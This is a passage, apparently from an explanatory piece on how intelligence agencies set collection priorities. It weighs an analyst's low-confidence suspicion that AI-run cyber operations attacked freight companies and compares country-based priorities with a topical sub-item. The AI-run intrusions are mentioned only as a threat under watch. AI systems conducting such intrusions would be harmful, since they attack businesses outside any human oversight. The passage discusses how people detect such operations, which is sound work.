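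She could still be wrong. The buyer in Marland might be a criminal, and any of the other three buyers might have attacked the freight companies. An analyst assigned to look for AI-run operations may also be too quick to see one, and a person using ordinary automated tools could have produced some of the same records. Her low confidence is appropriate, and another agency should check the match before any official publicly accuses Marland.

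The sub-item helps only because the ally noticed the sale. Without the ally's report, she would have the same intercept and the same doubts as the country analysts. Neither design prevents the intrusions or detects the professor's move, which a separate topic with its own expert might have caught.

The Director may now want to assign more people to the case. Under the country design, he would have to raise either Marland's cyber operations or the larger state's to Priority 1 before anyone knew which was responsible. With the sub-item, he could raise AI-run operations as a whole without naming a culprit.
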